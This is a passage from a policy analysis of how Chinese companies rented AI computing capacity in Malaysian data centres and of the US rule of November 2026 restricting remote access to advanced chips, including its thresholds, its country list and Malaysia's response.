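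An estimate based on imports counts the servers as Malaysian computing power, but a customer in Hangzhou may decide remotely what to train on them and then download the finished model. Evidence of how often this happens comes from industry estimates, suppliers' contract terms and press reports about particular deals, and most of it is thin.

### How much of Malaysia's capacity serves China

The broadest figure is an estimate from unnamed people in the industry, reported by Teoh, that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. These people know their own tenants but not necessarily their competitors', and there is no official register to check the estimate against, because data centres don't have to name their end users. The estimate appeared on 13 November 2026, when data-centre companies were expecting new American controls and had a reason to stress how much business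 was at risk.

"Serves the Chinese market" is also a vague description. It could cover a Beijing company training a language model or a Chinese video app storing clips for viewers in Jakarta. Half of the capacity is 700 megawatts. If half of that ran AI chips, at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, Chinese customers would have access to 175,000 to 233,000 chips, equivalent to between 230,000 and 440,000 H100s, depending on the generation. Epoch AI's central estimate for chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. On these assumptions, renting in Malaysia alone would give Chinese companies a third to two-thirds as much computing power as smuggling did. The figure could be far lower if most of their servers there don't have AI chips.

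Nvidia's contract terms also suggest that Chinese demand was large. Teoh reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. A company has little reason to set such a limit unless it expects some partners to approach it. The cap doesn't show how large the demand was, and it doesn't confirm the estimate of "about half", although the numbers are similar. The cap is a maximum for each of Nvidia's cloud partners, while the estimate covers all data centres, including those that only rent out space and don't buy chips.

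The cap also depends on whom a partner counts as Chinese and whether it measures its services in revenue, chips or hours. A partner with 10,000 chips could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and comply. Only Nvidia enforces the cap, and strict enforcement would reduce its sales.

### Reports of particular deals

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese engineers carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia, trained models on chips there, and took the models home. They presumably carried the data by hand because very large datasets are slow to send over a network. The report is specific enough to be good evidence that such arrangements existed, but it describes only one group of engineers, so it cannot be used to estimate the total. It also shows that someone monitoring international network traffic could miss foreign use of the chips.

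*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes a second case, citing a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. If that is right, Speedmatrix would be named on the customs declarations and YTL on the electricity bill, so Alibaba would appear in neither record. Megaspeed has said its business is lawful, and renting computing power to Alibaba did not in itself breach US law at the time.

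Even investors had trouble judging such arrangements. YTL Power, the listed company that holds YTL's data centres, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week of 10 November 2026 as shareholders tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed. One analyst told Teoh the consequences would be significant "if Megaspeed accounts for a meaningful portion" of YTL's capacity. If an analyst who follows the company does not know how much of its capacity one tenant uses, outsiders are unlikely to be able to work out the share of Chinese users in a whole country.

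Tencent's reported lease with Oracle, since cancelled, is the clearest example of a large direct deal. It suggests that Chinese companies could rent from the biggest American cloud providers as well as from little-known intermediaries.

### What was lawful before November 2026

US export law has traditionally controlled the transfer of items such as chips, software and technical information. A cloud customer sends in data and gets results back, but receives none of these items. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that until the new rule, US controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would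 require a licence.

By contrast, selling the hardware to Chinese-owned companies abroad required a licence from November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*.

Long leases are harder to classify than short rentals. US rules treat a change of end user within a country as a transfer, which can require a licence. A customer who rents an hour on a shared machine is hardly its end user, but a tenant with sole use of several halls of servers for five years might be.

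The new rule includes statements about whether earlier deployments were legal, which has added to the dispute. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Data centres could face questions about old contracts that they considered lawful when they signed them. Law firms have clients in the industry, which gives them a reason to read the old rules generously. But the bureau itself issued the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and its decision to write a new control suggests that the old ones did not clearly cover ordinary rentals.

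### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public had commented on it. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026, it came into force three days later, and comments are open until 19 January 2027. Following an executive order, the text uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where other documents use "AI".

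Under one part of the rule, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba would be covered. BIS will decide applications case by case, without a presumption of denial.

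The requirement also applies to later changes of use. If a data centre in Johor imports chips for European clients and later rents them to a Chinese company, whoever makes that change needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is to their future supply, presumably because they can continue the service with chips they already have, without another export.

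Commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer, are exempt. This could leave much Chinese demand unaffected. The exemption will also be hard to check, because a company can use the same GPUs to rank videos and, later that day, to train a language model.

The other main part requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final users are. Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore still equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian cloud company with only Malaysian customers generally needs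 one. The exemption applies only to the country requirement, so an American company that rents out large amounts of computing power to Tencent there is still subject to the control on serving Chinese customers.

### How many chips the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total across all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

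| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 2,400 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | about 40,000 | 300 | 38 |

At the prices used earlier, that is about $26 million of H100s or $15 million of B200s. Four racks of 72 B200s would be just under the threshold, and a fifth would exceed it. As chips improve, smaller groups of machines will reach the same threshold.

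The limit is low compared with the deals that prompted the rule. The 68.4 megawatts that Megaspeed rented from Bridge Data Centres could run at least 34,000 chips, about 45 times the limit even if they were all H100s. However, small customers can still stay under the limit, such as a Chinese start-up that rents 50 H100-generation servers.

A company could try to stay below the threshold by dividing its machines among several buildings, so BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. To keep 20,000 H100s below the threshold, a company would need at least 27 separate sites with no such link between them. Training one large model on all the chips would then be very hard. Running a finished model for customers would be less affected, because each site can answer requests independently.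 The rule covers both uses but is therefore likely to restrict training more.

### The evidence for choosing the five countries

The rule's summary says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and its background section calls the risk "unacceptable". The rule gives no import totals, customs gaps or other trade figures with either statement. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article on a small news site, says the rule gives no country-by-country account of the evidence for choosing these five.

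BIS stated a conclusion about risk without showing whether trade data contributed to it. It may well have relied on intelligence or ongoing investigations that it could not publish. The rule therefore does not confirm that the import surge in Malaysia was diversion.

The list only partly matches the public evidence. Malaysia and Singapore feature in the largest criminal cases, one American case involves Thailand, and SemiAnalysis found suspiciously expensive servers in Chinese imports from both Malaysia and Indonesia. Brazil is also on the list, but the main public cases provide no comparable reason to include it. Vietnam and India are not on the list, although C4ADS's 50 shipments went through both countries as well as Malaysia. Vietnam may be absent because US law has long placed it in Country Group D:1, for which the rule restores a licence requirement. India's absence is harder to explain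 on that evidence. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

### The case for the rule

The central argument for controlling remote access is that a ban on selling chips achieves little if the same customer can rent them in a nearby country. A model trained in Johor is as useful to its Chinese owner as one trained in Shenzhen. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule aims to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. The rule lists the uses that worry the government, including cyber-espionage, disinformation and the development of weapons of mass destruction.

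The rule also has support in Congress. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, said it closed loopholes China had been "exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers were trying to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill.

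The country requirement is justified separately, because it should make large smuggling schemes harder if BIS has enough staff to examine the applications. Importing chips into Malaysia through a local company now requires a licence, so BIS can examine the buyer before the chips leave the factory.

A counterargument is that renting gives the United States more control than smuggling does. American officials can press a landlord to end a lease, as they reportedly did with Oracle, but they can't recover a server smuggled into Shenzhen. If the rule cuts off lawful rentals, some Chinese companies may pay smugglers for chips instead. Others may buy Chinese chips, which would help Nvidia's competitors there. The strength of this argument depends on how easily Chinese companies can replace the rented machines. Epoch AI's range for smuggling is too wide to settle this, but a company that needs tens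 of thousands of chips in one place would probably struggle to replace them.

### Objections from industry and Malaysia's reply

Companies have complained mainly about uncertainty. Morrison Foerster warns of major implications for many industries and identifies the threshold and the way linked sites are added together as key subjects for comments to BIS. Under the rule, data centres and chip exporters must investigate direct and indirect Chinese ownership of their customers. This may take much longer for a cloud company with owners in several countries than for a well-known bank. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance and support with the licensing requirements.

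How the government produced the rule also drew criticism. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Malaysian companies had been expecting such controls, and officials had been debating remote access for years.

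Bureaucracy Times raises the more substantial objection that the rule does not show how much diversion the new licences would stop, or whether better enforcement of existing law would have stopped as much. In the Supermicro case, the alleged conspirators deceived auditors and inspectors with fake servers. People willing to do that might also lie on a licence application, but the application would bring the buyer to the bureau's attention.

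Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the rule, AsiaOne reported. He was also asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of data-centre services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). The treatment of these services matters to landlords like YTL, whose tenants may have Chinese customers of their own.

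Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim gave a fuller reply in parliament on 1 December. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepted a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies could go only to the United States, but rejected any condition that would stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said he had told President Trump this at a meeting in Manila.

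Anwar's remarks do not quite address the published rule, which restricts chips going into Malaysia and the computing services that data centres provide with them. He was speaking about factories and exports, and perhaps about wider trade negotiations. The rule does not forbid Chinese investment in Malaysia, but it will make it much harder to get Nvidia chips for a data centre built to serve Chinese companies. Some Chinese investors may therefore leave even if Anwar keeps his promise to them.

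BIS also expects governments to help enforce the rule. It says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, tougher licensing or a lower status in the export control system. Johari replied that Malaysia could not enforce the controls without knowing who was importing the chips, and he asked the United States for a list. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia has also told the operators of 117 approved data-centre projects not to host or do business with the seven blacklisted Megaspeed companies. The request for a list is reasonable, since BIS will now collect much of this information, but in making it Malaysia also admitted that it had allowed billions of dollars' worth of AI servers into the country without recording who used them.

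The economic risk to Malaysia is considerable. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) singles out projects that depend on Chinese demand as being at risk, and the industry already faced questions about financing and returns. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Approvals for the first half were RM95.8 billion. If the two totals cover the same kinds of project, only about RM28 billion came in the third quarter, compared with an average of RM48 billion in each of the first two. Investment may therefore have been slowing before the rule, in which case a weak final quarter would not be due to the rule alone.

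### How the rule will change the import figures

Malaysia's imports of AI servers will probably fall, at least for a time, as companies without an American parent wait for licences. The fall would not show why shipments had stopped, because a Malaysian bank waiting for a licence and a smuggler who has given up would both reduce the total in the same way.

The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months' notice, but this rule took effect three days after BIS filed it. Companies had little time to buy ahead, so the November 2026 figures are unlikely to show a peak like that of April 2025. Morrison Foerster notes a 30-day exception for qualifying shipments already on their way, so some servers could still arrive without a licence until about 19 December. January 2027 will be the first full month under the new requirements, but a single month will be hard to interpret, and the Lunar New Year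 holiday often distorts trade in early spring.

Malaysia's total server imports may not fall for long, because American companies can keep importing. Anwar mentioned a $15 billion project by Google. At the cost per gigawatt of the New Carlisle site in the United States, that would pay for almost half a gigawatt of fully equipped AI data centres. Malaysia could lose many of the projects that serve Chinese companies and still import billions of dollars' worth of servers a year. Those imports would be better evidence than earlier ones of computing power for American companies, although an American owner can have customers anywhere.

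Some orders may move to countries outside the list. A cloud company with no Chinese customers could avoid the country requirement by building in the Philippines or India. A company that serves Alibaba on a large scale could not avoid the control on Chinese customers by moving, because that control applies everywhere. A new import surge in an unlisted country could therefore come from lawful companies choosing an easier location or from traders seeking a less closely watched route. Analysts will need figures for each country, because the Taiwan ASEAN Studies Center's combined figure for the smaller importers would hide some of these moves by adding Thailand and Indonesia, which are on the list, to the Philippines, which is not.

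Electricity use will also become harder to interpret. If Chinese tenants leave by February 2027 and nobody replaces them at once, the servers they rented will be idle and the load on Malaysia's grid will grow more slowly or fall. An analyst comparing imports with electricity use could mistake this for chips leaving the country. The servers' owners will also have more trouble selling them, because a transfer within Malaysia to anyone but an American company generally needs a licence. That could leave more chips in warehouses and give some owners a stronger motive to sell to smugglers.

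BIS should have much better evidence. Exporters' reports will cover AI chips going to American companies in the five countries, and licence applications will cover most of the rest. Suppose Taiwan records $2 billion of servers exported to Malaysia in one month. If the reports account for $1.2 billion and licensed shipments for $300 million, the remaining $500 million should be ordinary servers. If those servers cost $400,000 each on average, officials would have good reason to check whether they contained AI chips.

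Outsiders can't make this comparison unless BIS publishes totals, because individual licence applications are confidential. Malaysia could make it if Washington supplies the list of importers. According to The News International, the list would let Malaysia track shipments in a public registry. Such a registry would be more useful than any import series published so far, because it would name the companies that are supposed to have the chips. It would also have to name their customers to cover remote access.
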